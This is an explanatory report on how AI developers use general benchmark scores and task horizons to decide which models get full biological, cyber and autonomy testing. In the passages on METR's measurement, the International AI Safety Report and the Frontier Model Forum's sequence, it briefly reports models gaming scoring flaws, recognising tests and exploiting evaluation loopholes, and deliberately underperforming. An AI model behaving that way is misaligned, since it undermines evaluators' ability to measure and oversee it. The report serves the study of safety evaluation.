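# General ability measures as triggers for biological, cyber and autonomy tests of AI models

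## What is a general screening trigger, and what is it meant to save?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could lead to severe harm. The main worries are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and autonomous action, which includes carrying out AI research with little human direction. These tests are called dangerous capability tests. The thorough versions take weeks and need specialists, and a large developer trains more models than it could test this way. Several safety policies therefore start with an easier measurement of a model's general ability, either its average score on benchmarks (standardised tests) or the length of task it can complete. The developer runs the thorough tests, called the full assessment, only if the result reaches a set value, the cut-off. A result that requires the developer to run the full assessment is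 called a screening trigger.

In an invented example, a developer finishes training a model called Heron. The developer's policy requires a full assessment of any model with a task horizon of at least 90 minutes, meaning that the model can complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person that long. Heron's horizon is two hours, so it gets the full assessment. Virologists question a version of Heron that no longer refuses dangerous requests. Security engineers test whether it can break into practice networks, and machine-learning engineers compare its research work with that of human experts. After three weeks the developer concludes that Heron falls short of the policy's danger level in every domain, and releases it with ordinary safeguards. In the same month the developer finishes Heron Mini, a smaller model with a horizon of 40 minutes. Because that is below the cut-off,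 Heron Mini skips the full assessment and reaches customers within days. The policy saves work only on Heron Mini, and the risk is that the skipped assessment would have found a dangerous ability.

### What the costlier tests involve

The most detailed public account of industry practice is *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. In biology, a developer may ask a model troubleshooting questions about virology and compare its answers with those of trained professionals. A more realistic test is a controlled trial in which novices attempt laboratory tasks relevant to engineering a pathogen. One group has the model, and a control group has only standard online resources. The difference in their success measures how much the model helps.

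Cyber tests are often "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In harder versions, the model must find unknown flaws in test software and link them into a complete attack without human guidance. For autonomy, testers give the model research-engineering problems, such as writing a more efficient algorithm, and score its solutions against those of human experts.

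The time and resources a test takes depend more on its realism than on its domain. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can finish a mostly automated comparison with earlier models within days. Testing for a specific bottleneck, an obstacle such as laboratory skill that now stops most would-be attackers, takes from a few days to a couple of weeks once the testers have the model, and longer if they need more expert advice after the first findings. The Forum gives no duration for simulations of a whole attack, a category that includes trials with human participants. It calls these simulations "extremely resource intensive" and suggests that developers might run them periodically, to gauge risk across the field, instead of once per model. It doesn't give a price for any of the three kinds of test.

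Much of the staff time goes into elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and fine-tuning to bring out the most a model can do. Testers need a version of the model that refuses less, since an attacker may find a way around its refusals. They also need help from the people who trained the model, and outside specialists to play the part of attackers in red-teaming. Doing too little of any of this makes a model look weaker than it is.

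Autonomy testing has the best public record of time spent, because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes its work. Before the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days and tried it on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition in AI research engineering. METR called that evaluation preliminary. Its deepest study so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the work had occupied her colleagues for "the last few months". Much of the evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

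There is only a rough indication of how much testing costs. In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR estimated that each of its three main lines of work, including research on autonomous capabilities, could use about $5 million in 2026. That is a year's budget for a research programme, so testing a single model should cost much less.

### How a task horizon is computed

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), defined the 50% task horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Human time provides a common scale of difficulty. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, which is usually several times less.

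The measurement begins with people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can score. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The model then attempts every task six times. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

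$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $b$ is the steepness of the curve, and $h$ is the horizon. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of task length changes the exponent by the same amount, whether from one hour to two or from eight to sixteen.

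Suppose Heron's testers have ten tasks at each of four lengths (15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours), and Heron makes 60 attempts at each length. It succeeds 53 times on the 15-minute tasks, 40 times on the 1-hour tasks, 20 times on the 4-hour tasks and 7 times on the 16-hour tasks. The best-fitting curve has a steepness of about 0.68 and crosses 50% at 120 minutes, which gives Heron its two-hour horizon. The same curve crosses 80% at about 29 minutes, so a policy that required 80% reliability would give Heron a horizon only about a quarter as long. Any cut-off in hours therefore needs a stated success rate.

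A model with a two-hour horizon can also have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks, rather than about 50% on each. According to METR, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR reports that measuring a model's task horizon usually takes at least one to two weeks, although the roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day. The extra time goes to fixing broken equipment, repairing tasks, and checking for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. The Forum allows about as much calendar time for a bottleneck test. Screening by task horizon therefore reduces the work of virologists and red-teamers more than it shortens testing, though one measurement can serve all three domains. Screening by benchmark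 average saves both expert work and calendar time.

METR's newest figures are in the 20 November 2026 update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon at the frontier doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The 2025 paper found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace from 2024. Cotra (2026) gives an account of early 2026 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

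| METR added the model | Model | 50% task horizon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | about 110 minutes | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | about 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | about 12 hours | Cotra |
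| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | about a working week | Faisal |

METR changed its set of tasks twice over this period, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the horizon is clearly growing fast. A doubling every seven months multiplies it a little more than threefold in a year, and a doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it tenfold. Every model in the table would clear the hypothetical 90-minute cut-off. A screen set at that level would now send any model near the frontier to full assessment, so it would sort only the smaller and cheaper models.

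Recent horizon estimates are uncertain. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. By May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of their human completion times are estimates. The results also depend on how the data are analysed. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%.

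*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside re-analysis, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the results. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by about as much as one skilled person differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. This is a problem for screening because a cut-off applies to the horizon, not to its trend. An error of that size would put Heron's true horizon anywhere from 52 minutes to 4.6 hours, a range that includes the 90-minute cut-off. The same error would not change the screening result for Claude Opus 4.6, because its whole interval lies far above the cut-off.

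Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A rule that requires new tests each time a model's time horizon grows by a given multiple would trigger after quite different amounts of progress at different points on the scale.

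Some critics say the horizon exaggerates what models can do in ordinary work. Faisal reports an estimate by the author Ramez Naam, based on internal company data, that real-world horizons at 80% success are about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. That gap is serious for forecasts of automation, but it matters less for a screen, which only has to put the dangerous models above the cut-off and most of the harmless ones below it.

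### Misses, false alarms and sensitivity

Four counts measure how well a screen does that job. Suppose a developer trains 50 models and five of them have a dangerous ability.

| | Model has the dangerous ability | Model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **At or above the cut-off: full assessment runs** | 4 (correctly flagged) | 6 (false alarms) |
| **Below the cut-off: no full assessment** | 1 (miss) | 39 (correctly skipped) |

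A miss, or false negative, is a model that has the dangerous ability but falls below the cut-off. A false alarm, or false positive, is a model that goes through the full assessment and turns out to lack the ability, as Heron did. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the screen flags, here four out of five, or 80%. If each full assessment takes a team two weeks, testing all 50 models would take 100 team-weeks. Using the screen cuts this to 20, saving 80 team-weeks, but leaves one dangerous model without a full assessment.

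A false alarm wastes some weeks of expert time, but a miss is far worse because it can put a dangerous model on the market with no special safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may therefore err on the side of sending too many models for further testing. A lower cut-off sends more models for testing but also produces more false alarms.

In practice a developer can fill in only the top row of the table, because models below the cut-off never get the full assessment. A miss therefore looks the same as a correct skip until someone misuses the model. The only direct way to estimate sensitivity is to run the full assessment on some models that the screen would have skipped, which reduces the saving.

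The full assessment can also miss dangerous models. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. If the screen flags 80% of dangerous models and the full assessment identifies 90% of those, the developer catches 72% overall. Better experts in the full assessment cannot catch a model that the screen failed to flag.

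### A trigger for tests is not a threshold for safeguards

A screening trigger is easy to confuse with a capability threshold, which is the level of a dangerous ability at which a safety policy calls for stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model or restrictions on who may use it. When a model crosses the trigger's cut-off, the developer must test it for dangerous abilities. The developer must strengthen safeguards if it finds that the model has reached a capability threshold, or can no longer rule that out.

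Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a capability threshold for AI research. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the company reaches it when two conditions hold. Overall progress in AI capabilities must be running, or be about to run, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, and not from more computing power or other inputs. A benchmark average can't establish that both conditions hold, which is why METR's investigation took months. Even METR's ten-day evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 came with a statement that it was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

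Confusing the two lines leads people to conclude that a model is dangerous or safe without evidence. Heron's two-hour horizon was no evidence that it could help anyone make a weapon, so a headline saying it had "crossed a danger line" would have been wrong. Heron Mini's 40-minute horizon meant only that the policy did not require anyone to check whether it was safe.

Developers can also strengthen safeguards without a firm finding that a model is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025, when pre-release tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company that does this for every capable model has less need for a precise full assessment, but it still has to decide which models count as capable.

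### Why screen at all?

The case for screening is that the people and time needed for full tests are scarce. Few people can judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work, and every developer wants them. METR says that it has limited capacity and cannot promise comprehensive coverage. Between early February and early May 2026 it posted time horizons for eight models, but it still had none for three other recent ones, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. New models also come out quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 followed Claude Opus 4.5 after two and a half months, and a trial with human participants could easily outlast the period in which the model it studied was the newest one.

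Most models are not at the frontier. Large developers have many research groups training models of different sizes, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that models expected to stay well below frontier level on broad indicators typically skip the later assessments. If stronger models have already completed the full tests without alarming results, another month of virologists' time on a weaker one would probably teach little. Developers can also run the general ability measures during training, so that they notice an unexpected jump early enough to book experts before the release date is close.

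A general trigger assumes that a model with modest general ability also has modest dangerous abilities, which may not always be true. Bengio and colleagues describe current capabilities as "jagged" because leading systems do well on some hard tasks but fail at simpler ones. METR draws its horizon tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a model could improve a great deal at biology without its horizon changing. The Frontier Model Forum allows for such cases. Some developers exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computation from these tests, but not models with specialised abilities, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. The Forum also advises that a new ability to help with practical laboratory work could justify thorough testing, even if the model scores below the frontier on general benchmarks.

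## Which safety policies and codes test general ability first?

Few published policies require the developer to run the full assessment once a model reaches a fixed general score. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies. Among the testing schedules it quotes, only the one from Magic, which builds coding models, includes a benchmark score. Other policies leave more to judgement and use general ability for different purposes. A developer far behind the leaders can use it to show that it doesn't yet need a programme of dangerous capability tests. A company with dozens of models can use it to pick the few that need testing, and a company that keeps updating one model can use it to decide when its old test results no longer hold.

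### Developers behind the frontier

The most explicit design is a template that no company has to follow. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for smaller developers to adapt, with blanks where the cut-offs go. A developer that adopts it treats a model as safe to build and release, as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, only while three conditions all hold:

- The model scores below the cut-off on every one of a set of general benchmarks.
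- It scores below the cut-off on every one of a set of cheap benchmarks in biology, cyber and AI research.
- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data, such as biological sequences.

METR suggests benchmarks to help developers fill in the blanks, and lists how well-known models and human experts have scored on each. It advises setting the cut-offs well below those scores.

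| Suggested benchmark | What it tests | Reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many academic subjects | o1 91.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.3%, GPT-4o 85.7% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | o1 42.6%, GPT-4o 39.0%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | GPT-4o 76.6%, Grok 2 76.1% |
| HumanEval | Short programming exercises | GPT-4o 91.0% |
| ProtocolQA | Questions about laboratory protocols | Human expert 79%, o1-preview 73.1%, GPT-4o 57.4% |
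| BioLP-Bench | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Average expert 38.4%, o1 33%, GPT-4o 20% |
| eyeballvul | Finding security flaws in real code | Claude 3 Opus 14.1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems, used here for AI research | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

With this list, a model is exempt only if it scores below the cut-off on each of the eight benchmarks. Suppose a developer sets its cut-offs at 80% on MMLU and 50% on ProtocolQA, and its new model, Plover, scores 71% and 54%. Plover is below the cut-off for general knowledge but four points above the one for laboratory protocols, so it is not exempt, and the developer must consider the other dangers as well as biology. An average over all eight benchmarks could have hidden the biology result. However, the stricter rule causes more false alarms, because every added benchmark gives a harmless model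 another chance to exceed a cut-off.

METR concedes that simple benchmarks are "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities". If a developer includes tests in which the model works as an agent, such as Cybench for cyber skills, METR also expects serious elicitation at this stage, which means trying several sets of tools and prompts, training the model to use tools, and reading the transcripts for simple failures. This makes the screen more trustworthy, but it also takes more work to run.

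Once any condition fails, the developer moves to the template's "Frontier Measures". The developer identifies tasks that a model would have to manage before it could do serious harm, and tests whether its own model can do them. The model counts as unable only if it still fails after as much elicitation as an attacker with a full copy of it might attempt. An internal committee and an outside organisation review the results and together decide which dangerous abilities the developer can rule out. Before training a larger model, the developer must also write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the next step won't cross a capability threshold without the right safeguards.

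The developer then repeats the tests at least every six months, and for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so a run that uses twice the computation with algorithms twice as efficient counts as a fourfold increase. The template also lets a developer argue in some cases that a model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing its general capabilities with those of an already tested model.

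The template's example of a safe reference point is the frontier of early 2024. If a developer used it today, most new general-purpose models would fail the conditions. The outdated screen would still be safe, but it would save little work. Moving the reference point forward requires evidence that the newer reference models were harmless. That evidence is harder to find from 2025 onwards, when several companies could no longer rule out biological danger from their models.

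Magic's policy is simpler. In the text that METR quotes, the trigger is accuracy above 50% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run. Magic seems to have chosen 50% to mark the frontier at the time, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of mid-2024, scored 48.8% on one version of the test. If a model scores above 50%, Magic must add "a full system of dangerous capabilities evaluations" and planned safeguards to its policy before substantial further development or any public release. If the tests aren't ready by then, the company halts development until they are.

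So Magic's trigger starts the work of building a testing programme, whereas most screens assume that the tests already exist. That suits a small company that doesn't want to pay for biosecurity specialists years before it needs them. But good tests take time to design, and a company that has just trained its best model yet has strong commercial reasons to hurry. Magic's policy covers cyberattack, automated AI research, models that copy and sustain themselves, and potentially biological weapons, so it uses a single coding score as a proxy for several quite different abilities. The board can raise the threshold if public evidence shows that models above it are safe to spread, and it can approve a change of benchmark. METR still listed the policy as Magic's current one in December 2025.

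G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, also starts with easy benchmarks but chooses ones relevant to each hazard. According to METR, G42 presumes its model is below a capability threshold if the model scores lower on those benchmarks than another company's model that testers have found to be definitively below the threshold. If the comparison can't rule the ability out, G42 runs in-depth tests. The first stage takes little effort and doesn't use a general measure, but it works only if somebody else has thoroughly tested a stronger model.

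### Choosing among a large company's models

Microsoft's problem is that it develops many models, a large share of them built for speed and efficiency and not for the highest possible ability. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in its February 2026 edition, therefore puts a "leading indicator assessment" before the full one. It measures six general abilities that the company regards as precursors to the dangerous ones:

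- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long documents
- spatial understanding
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

Microsoft runs the assessment on any model that counts as a frontier model under the EU AI Act or the corresponding laws of California and New York. It also assesses modified models, its own or another company's, if the fine-tuning used more than a third as much computation as training the base model. For a base model trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the threshold is $10^{25}$. If another company hasn't disclosed how much computation it used to train the base model, Microsoft sets the threshold at a third of $10^{25}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$.

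A threshold of a third of the base model's computation allows a great deal of fine-tuning. A team could train a model further on virology papers with a hundredth of the original computation and stay far below that threshold, because the rule depends on the amount of training, not its subject. Under METR's template, by contrast, special training on biological data ends the exemption. Microsoft partly guards against this problem by repeating the full assessment after significant fine-tuning that might affect a dangerous ability, but only for models that have already had that assessment.

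Microsoft runs the screen on each model in scope during pre-training (the long first phase of training on general data), after pre-training, after post-training, and before release. It then repeats the screen at least every six months, since better tools and fine-tuning can improve a model already in use. The 2025 edition, as METR quoted it, did not list the check after post-training. That addition matters because developers now teach models much of their reasoning and tool use during post-training.

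Microsoft's framework says the best models should typically score below 70% on the benchmarks it uses, so that there is still room to tell strong models apart. This figure is for choosing benchmarks and is not the cut-off. On MMLU, o1 and GPT-4o are only about six points apart in METR's list, while on ProtocolQA, o1-preview leads GPT-4o by almost 16 points. Based on METR's reference scores, Microsoft's rule would have excluded MMLU, MATH and HumanEval and allowed SimpleQA. METR's template can use nearly saturated tests because it is meant to show that a model is well behind, and a benchmark on which the best models score highly can still show that.

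Microsoft also requires that a benchmark measure an advanced ability, such as mathematical reasoning, rather than an application, such as predicting financial markets. The benchmark must also have enough questions to smooth out the randomness in a model's answers. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, its score has a standard error of five percentage points on a 100-question test and about 1.6 points on a 1,000-question test.

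Microsoft's framework requires further testing when a model is "demonstrating frontier capabilities". It doesn't set a score for this or specify how many of the six abilities must be at frontier level. A fixed score would be awkward to maintain, because Microsoft has to replace each benchmark as models approach the top of it. But without one, an outsider with all the results couldn't check whether Microsoft had applied its own rule.

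A model that meets the condition gets what Microsoft calls a deeper capability assessment, which includes thorough elicitation and involves qualified outsiders where the risk calls for it. Microsoft then rates the model low, medium, high or critical for each danger, considering what people could already do with other tools, including freely downloadable models. A model rated high or critical needs further review and safeguards before release. For loss of control and harmful manipulation, both new in this edition, Microsoft is still working out how to test and what to accept.

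Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful early sign of dangerous abilities currently available, but intends to move towards measuring those abilities directly as tests improve. It already draws on some domain knowledge by using its experts' lists of technical obstacles to help rule out some attack scenarios early.

The framework also uses task length, but to define the danger itself. For autonomy, a low rating covers models that can do a few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour. A medium rating extends to software tasks that take a few hours. A model is rated high if it can complete a range of general tasks that take several days and recover from complex errors, or if it can do the vast majority of coding at expert level. Microsoft doesn't state a success rate for any of these lengths. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week, at 50%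 success, makes a high rating plausible but not certain. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), which covers the year to June 2026, mentions the update on loss of control but no later one, so the February edition appears to be current.

### The Frontier Model Forum's sequence

The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar progression across its member companies, with an intermediate step. A developer first compares the new model with one it has already assessed, then tests for particular bottlenecks, and finally simulates a large part of an attack. This sequence reflects common practice and is not binding.

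A model can pass the comparison in two ways. It may be weaker overall than a model that the developer judged safe without special safeguards, or it may be about as capable as a model that needed safeguards, in which case the developer must give it the same ones. Some of the benchmarks are general, such as MMLU and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), and others relate to a danger, such as LAB-Bench for practical biology. During training, developers can also use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between ten equally likely options. Perplexity on scientific text can fall steadily long before a half-trained model can answer exam questions, so it is useful as an early signal.

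Whether a model gets the bottleneck tests depends mostly on how far it is from a capability threshold. If a new model is somewhat better than its predecessor but still far from any threshold, the developer may not run them, because even a large measurement error wouldn't put the model near one. Closer to a threshold, a small gain on a benchmark could correspond to a real increase in danger, and the Frontier Model Forum considers extrapolation less reliable. Many developers also decide in advance on a rise in scores or a period of time after which they will run fuller tests, however far away the threshold seems.

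The reasoning behind a bottleneck test is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose an attack has three steps, and a novice working alone has a 90% chance of managing the first, 5% the second and 80% the third. If the chances are independent, the novice completes the attack 3.6% of the time:

$$0.9 \times 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.036$$

A model that made the first and third steps certain would raise the chance of completing all three only from 3.6% to 5%. A model that helped only with the second step, raising its chance of success from 5% to 50%, would raise the total to 36%. The test therefore concentrates on the second step, which might be a laboratory skill that takes years to learn. If the model gives little help there, the developer can conclude that the risk is low without simulating the other steps.

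Failing a bottleneck test is evidence of low risk only if experts have found the real bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model that fails a test of inventing new biological threats might still help an attacker in other ways. Attackers could also combine two models with complementary strengths that would each fail the test alone. When a model removes every bottleneck experts can identify, the developer either adds safeguards as a precaution or moves on to simulating the attack. Companies often run these stages in parallel or go back and forth between them.

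Besides the specialised biological models and new laboratory skills that the Forum treats as exceptions, a surprisingly low score can override a reassuring comparison. The test equipment may have failed, or the model may be deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. The Forum advises that a score far enough below expectations can be a reason for more testing, whereas under a simple cut-off a low score always means less.

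### Deciding whether an update needs new tests

Google DeepMind gives general benchmarks a narrower role. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company runs a "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new frontier model outside Google, whatever the model's benchmark scores. General ability helps determine which models are assessed, because the framework defines a frontier model as one whose general reasoning and agentic abilities approach or exceed those of Google's other models. The company also considers general ability when it improves a model that has already been through the assessment.

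Google DeepMind counts two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A large improvement from post-training can therefore produce a new version rather than a new model. The screen for updates is important because a new version gets the full assessment only if the company decides that it needs one.

The screen, called a material capability change assessment, typically follows a post-training run. Staff compare the new version's origin, size, input types and general benchmark scores with those of the last version that had a critical capability assessment. If they find new abilities or a substantial improvement, they consider whether the change could undermine the reasons for judging the risk acceptable. At this point they may run light versions of early warning evaluations, the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. A new critical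 capability assessment follows only if they find such a change and conclude that it could undermine those reasons.

The baseline is a good choice because it allows small gains to add up. Suppose the Heron developer from the earlier example adopts this rule, and the version of Heron that had the full assessment scored 60% on a general benchmark. Four updates then score 62%, 64%, 66% and 68%. Each is only two points better than the one before, so a rule that compared neighbouring versions might never trigger new tests. This rule compares the fourth update with the last assessed version, which gives a gain of eight points.

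However, the condition for retesting has become narrower. In version 3.0, as METR quoted it, a meaningful new ability or a material increase in performance was enough to require another risk assessment, on the grounds that the old justification might no longer hold. Version 3.1 makes that possibility a separate requirement, so staff can find a clear improvement and still decide that no new assessment is necessary. This may avoid a lot of pointless testing, for example when a new version has improved at translation. It also makes the decision depend less on measurement and more on the judgement of the company that wants to release the model. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the update overall but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to anyone outside.

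A critical capability assessment consists mainly of early warning evaluations. Each relates to a specific threat and measures how close a model is to a "critical capability level", Google DeepMind's name for a capability threshold. The company sets an alert threshold slightly below each of these levels, in case a model reaches the critical level before the next assessment is due. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company must judge how far away the critical level is and plan a response, usually by preparing safeguards. If staff conclude that the level is still distant and the risk acceptable, they may adjust the alert threshold instead. Alert thresholds are part of the dangerous capability tests, so a model normally reaches one after screening is over.

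Google DeepMind may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if the responsible internal body would find the remaining risk acceptable even if the model had reached a critical level. The company may also apply its change assessment to models that aren't at the frontier, to see whether any of them needs full testing. For AI research, it may also consider how much its models speed up its own work, since it doesn't expect outsiders to try harder than it does to get such a speedup.

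Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, also introduced "tracked capability levels", which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, updated April 2026) describes them as a way to notice less extreme risks sooner. In late September, version 3.1 was still the newest edition on the company's list, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

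The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements, also separates light testing from full testing. Under Measure 1.2, in the text METR reproduces, a company runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, at suitable points throughout a model's life. These points can depend on time, training computation, the stage of development or how many people have access. The lighter evaluations don't have to meet the Code's standards for a full evaluation, which include state-of-the-art elicitation. Depending on the results, the company broadens or deepens its testing, or goes through the full process of assessing and reducing risk.

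The company must complete the full process at least once before it puts the model on the market, even if the model does well on the light tests. It must repeat the process if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. The light tests therefore matter mainly between these fixed points, when they can lead to an earlier full assessment.

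The Code doesn't require a company to bring in independent outside evaluators for a risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, though the company must still do its own assessment. The reference model must have come through the full process with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the Code appeared, and the company must know it well. The new model's scores on relevant light benchmarks can be at most negligibly higher than the reference model's. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, and know of no other difference that would increase the risk.

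This resembles the Forum's comparison with an earlier model, but it applies to one risk at a time. If a model matches its reference on cyber benchmarks, that result does not count for biology. METR's November 2025 template for company safety frameworks (METR, 2025) covers such models in a separate section of risk assessment, next to the section on deciding which risks to accept.

### Task horizons and other general scores

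None of these six designs uses a task horizon as its screening trigger. Magic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and METR's template all rely on benchmark scores, though Google DeepMind combines them with facts about how it built the model. The Forum comes closest, listing "real-world task completion" among the broad indicators that can exempt a model from further testing. Under the EU Code, the company chooses the light test. Anthropic is the developer that made task length a trigger.

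Several other companies have no such general first stage. According to METR, Amazon commits to testing the outer limits of each new frontier model's dangerous abilities before release. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold, and treats computation as a possible indicator of that increase. Meta's earlier policy began with tests in the risk domains themselves. Its newer *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. OpenAI divides its dangerous capability tests into automated evaluations and deeper investigations.

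| Design | What the developer measures first | What leads to more testing | What then runs | What overrides or limits the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's template for developers behind the frontier | General benchmarks and cheap domain benchmarks | Reaching the cut-off on any one benchmark | Tests of prerequisite tasks with strong elicitation, plus a safety case before scaling up | Special training on chemical or biological data |
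| Magic, as quoted in 2025 | LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark | Accuracy above 50% | Magic adds dangerous capability tests and safeguards to its policy | Development halts if the tests aren't ready |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Benchmarks of six general abilities | "Frontier capabilities", with no fixed score | Deeper capability assessment, with a rating for each danger | Repeat screening at least every six months |
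| Frontier Model Forum, common practice | General and domain benchmarks, compared with an earlier model | Nearness to a threshold, or a jump in scores | Bottleneck tests, then attack simulation if needed | Specialised biological models, new laboratory skills, suspiciously low scores |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | For updates: general benchmarks, size, origin and types of input | A material improvement that could undermine the earlier risk judgement | New critical capability assessment | Full assessment before a new frontier model's first release, except low-risk releases |
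| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Light evaluations of the company's choice | Results that call for broader or deeper assessment | Anything from extra tests to the full risk process | Full process before market release, whatever the light tests show |

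## What happened when Anthropic made task length a trigger?

Anthropic first treated task length as a sign of danger in itself. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards once a model could complete half of a set of tasks that each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. The tasks were simpler steps towards autonomous replication, in which a model gets money and computing power and keeps itself running without human help.

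A length in hours doesn't settle how hard such a test is. When Anthropic evaluated Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it used five tasks and counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. Heron, the invented model with a two-hour horizon, has only about a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task. But if its ten attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once about 90% of the time:

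$$1 - (1 - 0.204)^{10} \approx 0.90$$

Models tend to fail some tasks every time, so real attempts aren't independent and the true figure would be lower. Even so, one success in ten attempts is a much easier standard than METR's 50% success rate.

In October 2024 Anthropic changed the threshold to a checkpoint. Reaching it would lead to more testing but not automatically to stronger safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company made the change because it had set the original threshold while still working out what the threats were, and it no longer thought that abilities at that level called for the stronger safeguards.

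The same rewrite dealt with problems from the policy's first year, which Anthropic (2026) lists on its page of policy updates. The company had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low, but a member of its alignment stress-testing team later said that there had been significant under-elicitation, which didn't matter because the models were far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

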